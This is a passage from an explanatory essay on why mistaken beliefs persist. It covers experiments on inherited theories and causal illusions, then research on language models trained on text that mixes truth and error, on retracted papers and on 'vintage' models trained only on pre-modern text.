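| Average speed on the last attempt | 123.6 metres per hour | 145.7 metres per hour |
| Approximate time to roll one metre | 29 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Correct answers out of ten | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The fastest possible speed was about 154 metres per hour, so the chains made most of the possible improvement in four handovers. The students' understanding did not improve, but they could keep whatever had worked and make small changes to it, much as the navy kept using lemon juice while its doctors were wrong about acidity.

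In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory of what made the wheel fast and passed it on. These chains improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both the distribution of the weight and the better start, while 32 received a theory that covered just one of these and 18 received something irrelevant.

The incomplete theories were correct about one factor, but they narrowed what the next students tried. Students who inherited the advice to keep the weights near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than students without a theory on questions about weight placement, and worse on questions about the better start. Students who inherited only advice about the better start showed the opposite pattern. Some students without any theory also happened to build only balanced wheels, and they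 had the same gap in their understanding. The inherited theories probably limited students' understanding by keeping them from building wheels they could have learned something new from. The experimenters had not planned this analysis, so it needed a further test.

*Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people inherited theories that ranged from accurate to misleading. However accurate the inherited theory was, it narrowed both the solutions people tried and the theories they came up with, even though the conditions encouraged them to explore. The paper gives an example from early jet engines. Engineers attached the turbine blades near the inner end of the part that sat in the hot gas, so the disc that held them overheated. The engineers then had to make the disc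 from a heavier, more expensive and less reliable steel, and for years nobody noticed that the position of the joint was to blame.

The form of the advice may matter. In *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy*, people who received a rule of thumb produced more varied solutions than people who received a finished solution. Someone told to "avoid white mushrooms" can still try all the others, whereas someone given a complete recipe has no hint about what to change.

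Other researchers have repeated the wheel experiment with different results. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports a version from Lyon in which both the wheels and the students' understanding improved, even though the students received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* adds a third version, from Gothenburg, and concludes that copying and causal reasoning cannot really be separated. It seems that a practice can improve without better understanding, but researchers still dispute how often this happens.

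The track and weights in the wheel experiment stayed the same throughout, so no student had to replace a part without knowing what it did. The experiment therefore does not cover a change of materials, such as the navy's switch from lemons to limes.

### Useless drugs that seem to work

Doctors who watched feverish patients recover after bleeding had to judge whether the treatment had helped. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* describes how psychologists study such judgments. Volunteers see the records of invented patients one at a time and learn whether each took a drug and whether each recovered. They then rate how effective the drug is, usually from 0 to 100. The experimenter has arranged for patients to recover just as often without the drug, so the correct rating is zero. People often rate it much higher, an error psychologists call a causal illusion.

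Yarritu, Matute and Luque (2015), in *The dark side of cognitive illusions*, studied what such a belief does to later learning. They asked 147 university students to imagine that they were doctors treating "Lindsay syndrome". Each student saw 100 patients, 70% of whom recovered with or without the drug. For 73 students, most of the patients took the drug, and for the other 74, most did not:

| | Most patients treated | Few patients treated |
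|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| Recovered without it | 14 of 20 | 56 of 80 |
| Average rating of the useless drug | 65 | 48 |
| Average later rating of an effective drug | 67 | 74 |

Both groups had enough information to see that the drug did nothing, but both overrated it. The students who saw 56 treated patients recover overrated it more than those who saw 14, although the recovery rate was the same.

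The students then saw another 100 patients. Half took the useless old drug together with a new one, and 90% of them recovered. The other half took neither, and 70% recovered. The new drug therefore helped, but the students who believed more strongly in the old drug rated the new one seven points lower than the other students did. They seem to have attributed some of the improvement to the old drug.

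This effect is small and barely statistically significant. Yarritu and colleagues also point out that the other group may have overrated the new drug. The experiment does not show that an early belief makes people slower to notice that a treatment is useless, because no patient in the second half took the old drug alone. It does illustrate how a doctor who already believes in bleeding will probably give too little credit to a new remedy if he tries it on patients he is also bleeding.

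The students may have given high ratings because they assumed that only the sickest patients took the drug. An equal recovery rate would then mean that the drug had helped. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* tested this explanation by telling some volunteers that chance had decided who took the drug. Their illusions were no weaker than those of the volunteers who weren't told.

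*Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* reports a limited benefit from teaching people how to test a claim. Practice alone seems to be less useful, since causal illusions can survive a long series of cases, as they did among Louis's colleagues, who had treated pneumonia for decades.

Medical training does not remove the problem either. In one experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system classified each patient as highly or slightly sensitive to a drug, and 118 participants then decided which patients should receive it. The drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. On average, participants gave it to 78% of the patients labelled "high" and 37% of those labelled "low". The AI's labels therefore influenced the experience that might have corrected them, since participants were bound to see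 more recoveries after treatment among the patients labelled "high", which is the pattern that misled the students.

### From short tasks to long-lived errors

Each session of the Lille wheel experiment took about 20 minutes, and each chain had only five people. We can't infer from a seven-point difference in a rating how long doctors would keep bleeding patients. The effect might fade after a week of practice or grow as people build careers on the belief.

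Laboratory tasks differ from medicine in ways that could make people look either better or worse at correcting mistakes. Saral and colleagues argue that most experiments make people look too good at discarding bad solutions, because participants get quick, accurate scores and have few tempting mistakes available. Physicians had neither advantage. But the students in the drug experiment could not read a rival's figures, visit a homeopath's ward or decide to leave more patients untreated, whereas doctors in Edinburgh could, and some eventually did.

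The experiments are more useful for predicting which errors will last. Causal illusions, such as the belief that a useless treatment works, are strongest when most people take the treatment and most would recover without it. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* cites evidence from outside the laboratory that people believe most strongly in alternative medicine for illnesses that often clear up naturally. People who take the herb echinacea for colds can keep believing in it through many colds. Fevers treated by bleeding met both conditions for a strong illusion, but scurvy at sea did not.

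The drug experiment may also help explain why Edinburgh doctors defended bloodletting after they had mostly stopped using it. By then, most of the patients they saw recover had not been bled, so their experience resembled that of the students who saw only 20 treated patients. Those students had less faith in the useless drug than the other students did, but they still rated it 48 out of 100.

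## Language models trained on text that mixes truth and error

The students who rated a useless drug already had experience of real medicine, but a researcher who trains a language model from scratch can choose every sentence it learns from, including how many are false and what kind of mistake they contain. Such experiments can test scattered mistakes separately from a consistent false theory, which is hard to do with historical evidence. Companies seldom publish the training text of the models they release, so errors in those models are harder to explain, but the errors do show which mistakes survive in practice.

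### Random mistakes and one consistent false rule

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained language models on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one, with no label showing which was correct. In one version of the text, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, they contained a coherent error, meaning that a single false rule produced the wrong answers to all problems of the same type. The models had between 3.5 million and 86 million weights, tiny by current standards.

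Krestnikov then compared the probability a model gave to the correct solution with the probability it gave to all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have written:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …)

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its text would score 50%, because half of the solutions to each problem were correct. Earlier experiments usually compared the correct answer with a single wrong one, which can be misleading. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and a model assigns a probability of 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each wrong one. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as any single wrong answer, even though the wrong answers together have half of the probability.

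| Weights in the model | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, coherent error | Coherent error, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

In the largest model, the correct solution had a modest advantage over random errors. The older kind of comparison would have made that advantage look much bigger, since the correct solution beat the one wrong solution in the text 87% of the time. The correct solution had no advantage over the coherent error at any model size.

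The smaller models' low scores against random errors reflect poor arithmetic and do not mean that training favoured the errors. When Krestnikov trained models on text with no false solutions, the smallest still gave more than a third of the probability to wrong answers it had never encountered, while the largest gave them 0.3%. In a second set of problems, the advantage over random errors appeared from 12 million weights upwards and reached 59.4% in the largest model.

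The scores against the coherent error are slightly below 50% mainly because the false rules produced solutions that were 0.58 tokens shorter on average. A model's probability for a whole solution is the product of its probabilities for each token, so shorter solutions tend to be more probable. When Krestnikov counted only problems whose solutions were equally long, the scores moved closer to 50%, as the last column shows.

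### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov originally explained the difference by compression. To predict text well, a model has to find patterns that describe it briefly. One set of rules covers all the correct solutions, but a model can only memorise random errors one by one. A coherent false rule is about as short as the true one, so compression gives neither an advantage. If this explanation were right, making the false rule more complicated should make a model more likely to favour the true one.

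Krestnikov tested this with a rule that added a number from a fixed list to the result of a multiplication. The rule was very simple with one number on the list and much longer with 64. In the models with 86 million weights, the correct share was 55.6% with one number, 51.9% with four, 52.6% with sixteen and 51.3% with 64, so lengthening the rule did not raise the correct share. The older measure rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, which had seemed to support the theory, but it rose because a model that had not learned the list divided its probability among many wrong answers.

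Another experiment used several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. With two false rules instead of one, the correct solution's success rate in single comparisons rose from 47% to 79%, which Krestnikov treated as the main evidence for compression in an earlier version of the paper. But the correct share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. He therefore withdrew his claim to have measured an effect of compression and kept the idea only as the motivation for the experiments.

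The list with one number is also an exception to the main result, and it shows that training does weaken some consistent errors. It is a single consistent rule, yet the correct solution scored 55.6% against it. The solutions were equally long, so length cannot explain this. The rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, which may matter, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

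A later experiment suggests that the effect of errors depends mainly on whether the model can predict them. Krestnikov used larger models and kept the same set of possible wrong answers, about 17 or 18 per problem, but changed how the program chose among them. When it chose at random, the correct share in models with 474 million weights was 54.9%. When the last digit of one number in the problem determined the choice, a learnable pattern, the share fell to 43.4%. Choices that depended on two or three digits were harder to learn and gave about 49%. Models with up to three billion weights showed the same contrast between random and easily predicted errors.

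Even when the errors were easy to predict, the models gave the correct solution nearly twice the probability of the wrong solution that the pattern selected. The correct share fell below half because the models also gave substantial probability to the other wrong answers. They may have moved towards the false system or just become less sure of the arithmetic, and Krestnikov did not save enough information to tell which. The two training texts also contained different problems.

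### From arithmetic to humoral medicine

A copyist's slip or a misremembered dose is like one of Krestnikov's random errors, while humoral medicine is more like an error with a learnable pattern. A reader who knew a patient's symptoms and age and the season could often predict a physician's treatment, even though treatments varied from patient to patient. If the comparison holds, a model trained on a medieval medical library would be somewhat protected against the slips but not humoral theory.

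The comparison with humoral theory is loose. The theory was fairly consistent about what a doctor should do, but it could be used to explain away any result, so it predicted treatments better than recoveries. A large library might contain enough reports of recoveries and deaths to count against it, whereas Krestnikov's false solutions came with no record of what happened when somebody used them. Real text also gives clues about who is reliable. In a test with Wikipedia paragraphs, Krestnikov changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of true and altered paragraphs favoured the true version in 46% to 49% of new pairs. Consistent errors can therefore survive training on ordinary prose too, though renaming countries is very different from constructing a theory of disease.

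A medieval library would not have contained equal amounts of truth and error. In Krestnikov's experiments, when 60% of the solutions followed the coherent false rule, the models favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80%, they favoured it in 90%. Random errors did not have this effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model with 86 million weights still gave the correct one a probability of 36%, more than its 20% share of the solutions. The four wrong solutions split the remaining 64%, so the correct one could still be the most probable single answer.

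### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had already shown in *Transcendence* (2024) that a model can use this to become better than the people it imitates. They trained models with 50 million weights to predict the next move in chess games from the website Lichess. The models received only the moves and result of each game, not the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500.

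The models' strength depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a program picks moves in proportion to the model's probabilities, so it makes human mistakes about as often as the humans did. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500, well above any player whose games they had learned from, but the third model did not surpass its players.

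Suppose 100 players face the same position. Forty find the good move, and the other 60 split evenly among twelve different mistakes. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the good move a probability of 40% and each mistake 5%. Near zero temperature it always plays the good move, which makes it better in this position than the group it copied. This amounts to a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues proved that in their setting, where all players contribute equally to every position, perfect imitation at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best player, because its expected result is the average of everyone's.

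Suppose that 60 of 100 players make the same mistake. Near zero temperature, the model makes it every time, although the other 40 players avoided it. A low temperature removes independent errors but makes a shared error more frequent. At that setting, a model trained on the writings of physicians who mostly recommended bleeding would have recommended it more consistently than they did.

Much of the chess models' improvement came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players' games, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model didn't outplay the people it learned from because stronger players make more similar moves, which leaves fewer separate mistakes to cancel. They found that stronger players' moves varied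 less in common positions. The explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to test it well.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran their tests with invented facts, which a model could not have learned earlier. They simulated experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on paragraphs by 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. On each question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 were split among many wrong ones.

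Abreu and colleagues accept that real non-experts often share misconceptions. In that case, a model can still surpass its sources if people write mostly about what they know. For two sources, A and B, this requires that the following product be positive on average over the questions:

(accuracy of A − accuracy of B) × (A's share of the text − B's share of the text)

Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and writes 80% of the text about law, while a chemist is right about 30% and writes the other 20%. The difference in their accuracy is 0.6 and the difference in their share of the text is also 0.6, so the product is 0.36. If the chemist wrote most of the legal text, the product would be negative. In the experiments, models reached high accuracy even when each expert knew only a small part of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about their own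 subjects.

This condition would have helped with garlic and magnets, at least once people who worked with magnets began to write about them. It would have helped much less with fevers, because physicians, who had studied humoral theory, wrote most of the text about them.

A model might also combine facts that no single source put together, a third route that Abreu and colleagues examine. Ibn al-Nafis may have done something similar when he worked out the path of the blood through the lungs from other people's descriptions. But this works only if the separate facts are correct. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors, as their chess models did, is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

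### Popular misconceptions

The internet contains many shared errors. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether language models repeat them, using 817 questions on 38 subjects, including health, law and superstition. The paper defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is probable given the model's training text. When asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, the language model GPT-3 answered that they may develop arthritis.

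The best model in 2021, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, answered 58% of the questions truthfully. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question answered 94% truthfully. "No comment" counted as truthful. Under a stricter standard, which required answers to be both true and informative, the model scored 21% and the person 87%.

Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered that you can't see anything in it, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at learning what people write, including the mistakes people make. They had also dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which accounts for part of its poor score. But larger models did better on similarly worded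 questions that involved no misconception, which supports this explanation.

This pattern did not last. OpenAI improved GPT-3's score considerably by training it further on people's judgments of its answers. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that by 2025 the highest scorers were often the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Small models still had trouble. *TriEval* (2026) reports scores of 40% for Llama 3 8B, 63% for Mistral 7B and 83% for the best of the small models it tested, and the questions they most often got wrong were about widely repeated myths. Claude Haiku scored 0%, but only because it wrote explanations when the marking program expected a single letter.

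The newer scores are hard to interpret for other reasons too. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that simple rules could get 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. A new version, made in response, offers two answers per question. *Judging by the cover* describes a method that can still separate true answers from false ones in the new version by features such as length, hedging and negation. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have learned them during pretraining.

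Still, the reversal is probably partly real. A myth like the one about knuckles now appears online alongside many articles that debunk it, and a capable model can learn from these too. Later training can teach the model to give the debunker's answer when a user asks a factual question. Neither kind of learning helps much when few people have written about the correction.

### Retracted papers

A journal that finds a serious problem with an article can retract it, which means withdrawing the article and publishing a notice. The notice is usually short, while the original claim may already have spread to news stories, reviews and other papers. Retractions therefore test what happens when a correction is much less prominent than the error.

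In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to assess the quality of 217 articles 30 times each. The articles had all attracted a lot of attention online. Most had been retracted, and the rest had been corrected or questioned. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the articles received average grades between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

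They also took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive, and only 1.1% called the claim false. A retracted claim can still be true, so not all the positive answers were mistakes. But one claim was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil of this species was a forgery, and the journal had retracted the article in 2012, more than a decade before the test.

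Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, put the question directly to three models that could not search the web. All 161 articles in this test had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training text ended:

| Model | Retracted articles it identified |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 of 161 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 of 161 (16%) |
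| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 (12%) |

A different question might have revealed more of what the models had learned, because they often answered that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction. They wrongly labeled an unretracted article as retracted in only about one answer in a thousand, so they were not simply guessing. When they did identify a retraction, they often gave made-up reasons for it.

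Taking a majority vote among the three models would have done worse than using the best one alone, because only 23 articles were identified by at least two models. All three missed the same 125 articles. This is another case of the correlated errors that Kim and colleagues found. Thelwall thinks overlapping training text is a reasonable explanation, since all three models probably learned of the same few well-known retractions.

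A model might make up for a missing notice if it could identify a bad study from the text alone. Thelwall tested three models on published articles from eight journals, and all three reported "clear errors" in most of the articles. Gemma 3 reported them in at least 97% of the articles from each journal. When a model flags almost every article, its flags don't help a reader decide which studies to distrust.

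Web search can supply the notice, but only if the program looks for it and uses it. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools in the summer of 2025 on fifteen retracted articles, ten of which were among the most cited retracted articles ever (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*). For each article, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary, then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for eight articles. Three tools designed for researchers did not get all five right for any article, and one of these, SciSpace, included retracted work without a warning in its answers on eight of the fifteen topics. Newer tools may well do better.

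Developers could also try to remove a retracted claim from a model after training. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested methods that train a model to stop giving particular answers. They wrote two sets of questions about the same 141 claims from retracted papers and trained the models on only one set. With one method, the share of exact answers from the model OLMo 3 fell from 88% to 45% on the questions it had trained on. On the other set, it fell only from 85% to 78%, so the model could still usually produce the claims when the questions were worded differently.

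Another method worked on both sets with a Llama model. The model's exact answers fell from 85% to 33% on the first set and from 76% to 13% on the second, but its score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 65% to 51%. Paul and colleagues kept only questions that OLMo could already answer, so the starting figures do not measure how many retracted claims models normally retain. The experiment is more useful for showing that a model can pass a test on a corrected claim and still repeat the claim when the question changes.

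### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Scanning electron microscopy is a common way to photograph very small things. "Vegetative electron microscopy" does not exist, but by April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two articles from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. When the two-column pages were scanned, the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the other. The phrase later appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a separate translation mistake, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

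The garlic belief probably began in much the same way, with a single letter in Pliny. The publisher Elsevier also defended the new error at first, saying the phrase was short for electron microscopy of "vegetative structures", according to *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* on Retraction Watch, a news site that follows scientific misconduct. The paper that used the phrase was about cellulose made by bacteria from date syrup. Elsevier later issued a correction.

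To test whether language models had picked up the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them pieces of the original articles to complete. The earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce "vegetative electron microscopy", but GPT-3 consistently did, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still did. Snoswell and colleagues think the phrase most likely entered the models through Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that many developers use for pretraining.

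It is less clear how much the models helped to spread the phrase. It became more common in the 2020s, when researchers began to use chatbots to write, but it was in print before GPT-3 existed. Retraction Watch describes signs that some of the papers came from "paper mills", businesses that sell fake research. Writers at these businesses may have copied from each other. Completing a sentence from a badly scanned article is also different from recommending the method to a user. But the test shows that pretraining can preserve a meaningless error that careful readers would notice at once.

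Developers can't easily remove such errors by deleting every page that contains the phrase, because they would also delete the articles that explain why it is nonsense. A model needs those articles to answer questions about the phrase correctly.

### Why current models reject bloodletting

Medical treatments that doctors have recently abandoned fall between popular myths and obscure retracted papers. Much of the text about such a treatment may date from before the trial that overturned it. No one seems to have published a test of current models on the hundreds of reversals that surveys of medical journals have collected. The closest evidence comes from five of the retracted claims that Thelwall and colleagues put to GPT-4o mini. For these five, all ten answers suggested the claim was false or unproven. All five were about health, and three concerned COVID-19 and ivermectin, face masks or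 vaccination. People had written a great deal about these subjects, and OpenAI may also have trained the model to be careful with them. Either could explain why the model did better on these claims than on the one about the cheetah.

Bloodletting is a much easier case. If a user asks a current chatbot whether bleeding cures fevers, it will answer that it does not. Most medical text on the internet is modern and explains fevers by infection, and when it mentions bleeding as a treatment for them, it usually describes the practice as a past mistake. The people who rate a model's answers in post-training also learned modern medicine at school. Modern medicine is a consistent system too, so a model has a second set of rules to learn besides the humoral ones, and far more text follows the modern rules.

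The old theory remains in the model. If a user supplies the opening of a seventeenth-century treatise on fevers, the most probable continuation may well recommend bloodletting, as such books did. A model can learn both old and modern medicine and produce either one, depending on the preceding text. The chatbot rejects bleeding because the question is modern, which makes a modern answer the likely continuation.

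The model learned this correction from later texts that reported it, so its answer is weak evidence about whether it could have reached the same conclusion from the books Benjamin Rush had read. To test this, researchers have to train a model without the later texts.

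## Language models trained only on old text

A period model, which many researchers call a "vintage" model, is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. Researchers can use one to test whether a learner with only the old books would correct the errors those books share. Felin and Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that it would not.

### The model of 1633

One thought experiment involves a language model in 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo for defending the view that the Earth moves round the Sun. Its training text includes everything published up to then, even the books of Copernicus and his followers. But far more of that text, produced over two thousand years by Aristotle, Ptolemy and many others, puts the Earth at the centre. Because a model learns which words tend to go together, it would respond to a question about Galileo by doing what the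 passage, as reprinted by the Vatican Observatory, describes: it would "restate, represent, and mirror the accumulated scientific consensus".

Galileo had read many of the same books but came to a different view. Felin and Holweg's explanation is that people can believe something before the data support it, and then use the belief to decide what to observe or build. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. Galileo fits too, since he turned a telescope on Venus and saw that it has phases like the Moon's, which he could not have learned from Ptolemy. A model that learns only from text cannot make observations of its own.

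On this account, a model trained only on old text also cannot distinguish a promising minority opinion from a foolish one. Tycho Brahe made the best measurements of stars and planets before the telescope, and he also believed in astrology. The model would sooner have produced text supporting his astrology than Galileo's claim that the Earth moves, because more of the old text supported astrology. On the same account, a model outputs a truth only when people have written it more often than competing claims.

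Experiments partly support this. When most of the solutions in Krestnikov's training text followed one consistent false rule, the models usually favored the false answer, and geocentric astronomy was also a consistent system. But a model's answer also depends on the text before it. After half a page by Kepler, who believed that the Earth moves, the most likely next sentence would probably be consistent with that belief.

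The Vatican Observatory's article also compares the model's imagined verdict on Galileo, "delusional and in no way grounded in science", with that of the Inquisition's advisers, who called the idea of a stationary Sun "foolish and absurd in philosophy". People had reached the same verdict, and some of them had better reasons than the number of books that agreed with them.

### The evidence against Copernicus

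The historian of astronomy Christopher Graney describes these reasons in *Setting Aside All Authority* (2015). If the Earth goes round the Sun, astronomers see the stars from opposite sides of its orbit in January and July, so the nearer stars should seem to shift, an effect called parallax. Brahe could measure angles to about one minute of arc, a sixtieth of a degree, and found no parallax. Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away for anyone to see it.

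Their reply led to a worse problem, because it required the stars to be enormous. To the naked eye, stars look like small discs, and Brahe judged a middling one to be about a minute of arc across. Since he saw no parallax, the Earth's whole orbit would have to look less than about a minute wide from that star. The star looked about that wide from the Earth, and the distance is the same in both directions, so the star had to be at least as wide as the Earth's orbit, or more than 200 times as wide as the Sun. Brighter stars had to be larger still. In Brahe's own system, the Sun went round a motionless Earth and the planets went round the Sun, so the stars could lie just beyond Saturn and be roughly as big as the Sun.

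Early telescopes made the stars' discs look smaller, but not small enough to solve this problem. Galileo put the width of a bright star at five seconds of arc, a 360th of the Sun's apparent width. If the star was the size of the Sun, it was 360 times as far away, and it should have shifted by about 19 minutes of arc over six months, which Brahe could not have missed.

The discs were an illusion caused by light spreading out as it passes through a small opening, such as a telescope or the pupil of an eye. Physicists did not explain this properly until the nineteenth century. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel finally measured the parallax of a star. The star's total shift was about 0.6 seconds of arc, roughly a hundredth of the smallest shift Brahe could detect.

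Other evidence was mixed. The phases of Venus ruled out Ptolemy's system but not Brahe's. Kepler's tables of 1627 predicted the planets' positions much better than earlier ones, which favoured a Copernican theory. But Galileo's favourite proof that the Earth moves, his explanation of the tides, was wrong. One Copernican, Christoph Rothmann, defended the giant stars by appealing to the power of God. In 1651 the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli listed 126 arguments, 49 for a moving Earth and 77 against, and Graney shows that he took the star sizes very seriously.

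If a model trained on text up to 1633 gave answers that contradicted Galileo, nobody could tell whether it had reproduced the most common opinion or learned the arguments of the best astronomers. The case also shows that observing the world can mislead people for a long time. Brahe's mistake about the stars came from looking at them, and he could not have corrected it with any instrument of his time.

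### Training on astronomy from before Copernicus

De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, carried out a small version of the thought experiment, first training a model with 110 million weights on 2,851 documents from the free online library Project Gutenberg. The documents included fairly recent literature and history because there was too little medieval text. A program removed passages about topics such as Copernicus, Galileo and the Earth's orbit. De Bernardis then trained the model further on a mixture that was four-fifths old astronomy and philosophy, including Ptolemy's *Almagest* and Aristotle's *De Caelo*.

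Before and after this second stage, the model completed 112 unfinished sentences 15 times each. Many were about the sky, such as one on why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. Claude Haiku 4.5, a modern model, labelled the results:

| Completions that | Before the old astronomy | After it |
|---|---|---|
| mention the Earth moving | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| clearly assert that the Earth moves | 4.2% | 3.3% |
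| favour a central or motionless Earth | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| discuss astronomy but take no clear position | 41.0% | 54.8% |

After training on geocentric books, the model put the Earth at the centre less often. It had picked up the cautious style of medieval scholars, and the share of completions with a hedge such as "it would seem" rose from 11.6% to 20.2%.

This is only weak evidence against Felin and Holweg because the model was so poor. The judge rated about 94% of its completions as only partly coherent. In one, the seasons return in a fixed order because Saturn "retires to the north", and in the next lines the Earth turns on its axis. The statements about a moving Earth also may not be new ideas. Aristotle and Ptolemy both described that view in order to argue against it, so the model could have reproduced it without the refutation. Some modern astronomy may also have got past the filter.

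De Bernardis also gave the old astronomy to Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model with about 7 billion weights. Its completions were much more coherent. The share that were clearly geocentric rose from 8.2% to 15.9%, and the share in which the Earth moves or the planets go round the Sun fell from 21.4% to 2.7%. Premodern explanations, such as those using epicycles and crystal spheres, rose from about 31% to 65%.

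According to De Bernardis, the training mainly changed which kind of explanation the model produced. Among premodern explanations, 24.3% were geocentric before and 23.5% after. Multiplying the share of premodern explanations by these figures gives

- before: 0.309 × 0.243 = 7.5%
- after: 0.654 × 0.235 = 15.4%

These are close to the overall geocentric rates, so geocentric completions roughly doubled because premodern explanations did. A stricter definition of "premodern" gave the same pattern. This account fits heliocentric completions less well. Their share of premodern explanations fell from 12.7% to 2.2%, so the training also changed which opinions appeared in those explanations.

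Qwen produced some geocentric astronomy even before the extra training, because the unfinished sentences it was given were in an old-fashioned style. But its training text almost certainly included modern astronomy too, so the experiment cannot show whether a model could have discovered that the Earth moves.

### Hindsight in modern models

Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1900 does not reliably remove later knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, although it would be much cheaper than training a model only on old text.

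An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests how much this knowledge can help. A model with 20 billion weights had to pick which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of the existing theory. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the original names, and in 48% when the experimenters replaced them with neutral ones. Guessing would give 50%.

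The model still got relativity right every time, because one of Einstein's formulas is recognisable whatever the letters in it stand for. Hindsight probably doesn't fully explain the other results. The experimenters invented two of the five cases, and the model also did much better on these with the names (83%) than without them (25%), so the names must have contained some other clue. Even so, a modern model that picks the right side of an old dispute may do so because its training text included the outcome.

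### The proposed rediscovery of relativity

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has proposed a harder test. Researchers would train a model on everything known up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

This test gives a fair chance to a learner that only reads. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists what Einstein started from: the constant speed of light, the laws of electricity and magnetism, the idea that a freely falling observer feels no gravity, and a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. All of this was in print by 1911, including the idea about free fall, which Einstein himself had in 1907. Writing down general relativity required no further experiments.

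If a model passed, it would show that reading can be enough to replace a coherent and successful theory when published measurements already conflict with it. We would learn less about medicine from this, because readers in 1750 had no comparable measurements of what bleeding did to people with fevers.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) cites Michael Hla's *Machina Mirabilis* (2026) as a recent attempt at the test. Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion weights on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. The model favoured the concepts of classical physics over those that replaced them, and did so more strongly after extra training on physics texts. Felin and Holweg would predict this, since the extra texts taught the classical theory. But when Hla gave the model experimental results that classical physics could not explain, it sometimes named the right idea.

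These successes are interesting but hard to interpret. Hla knew which results had turned out to matter and gave them to the model. A physicist in 1900 had to pick them out from many others, some of which were mistakes. Some modern ideas also had older versions. Newton thought that light consists of particles, so a model could call light a stream of particles without discovering anything. To show reasoning, a model would have to name the right idea more often when given anomalous results than when given ordinary ones.

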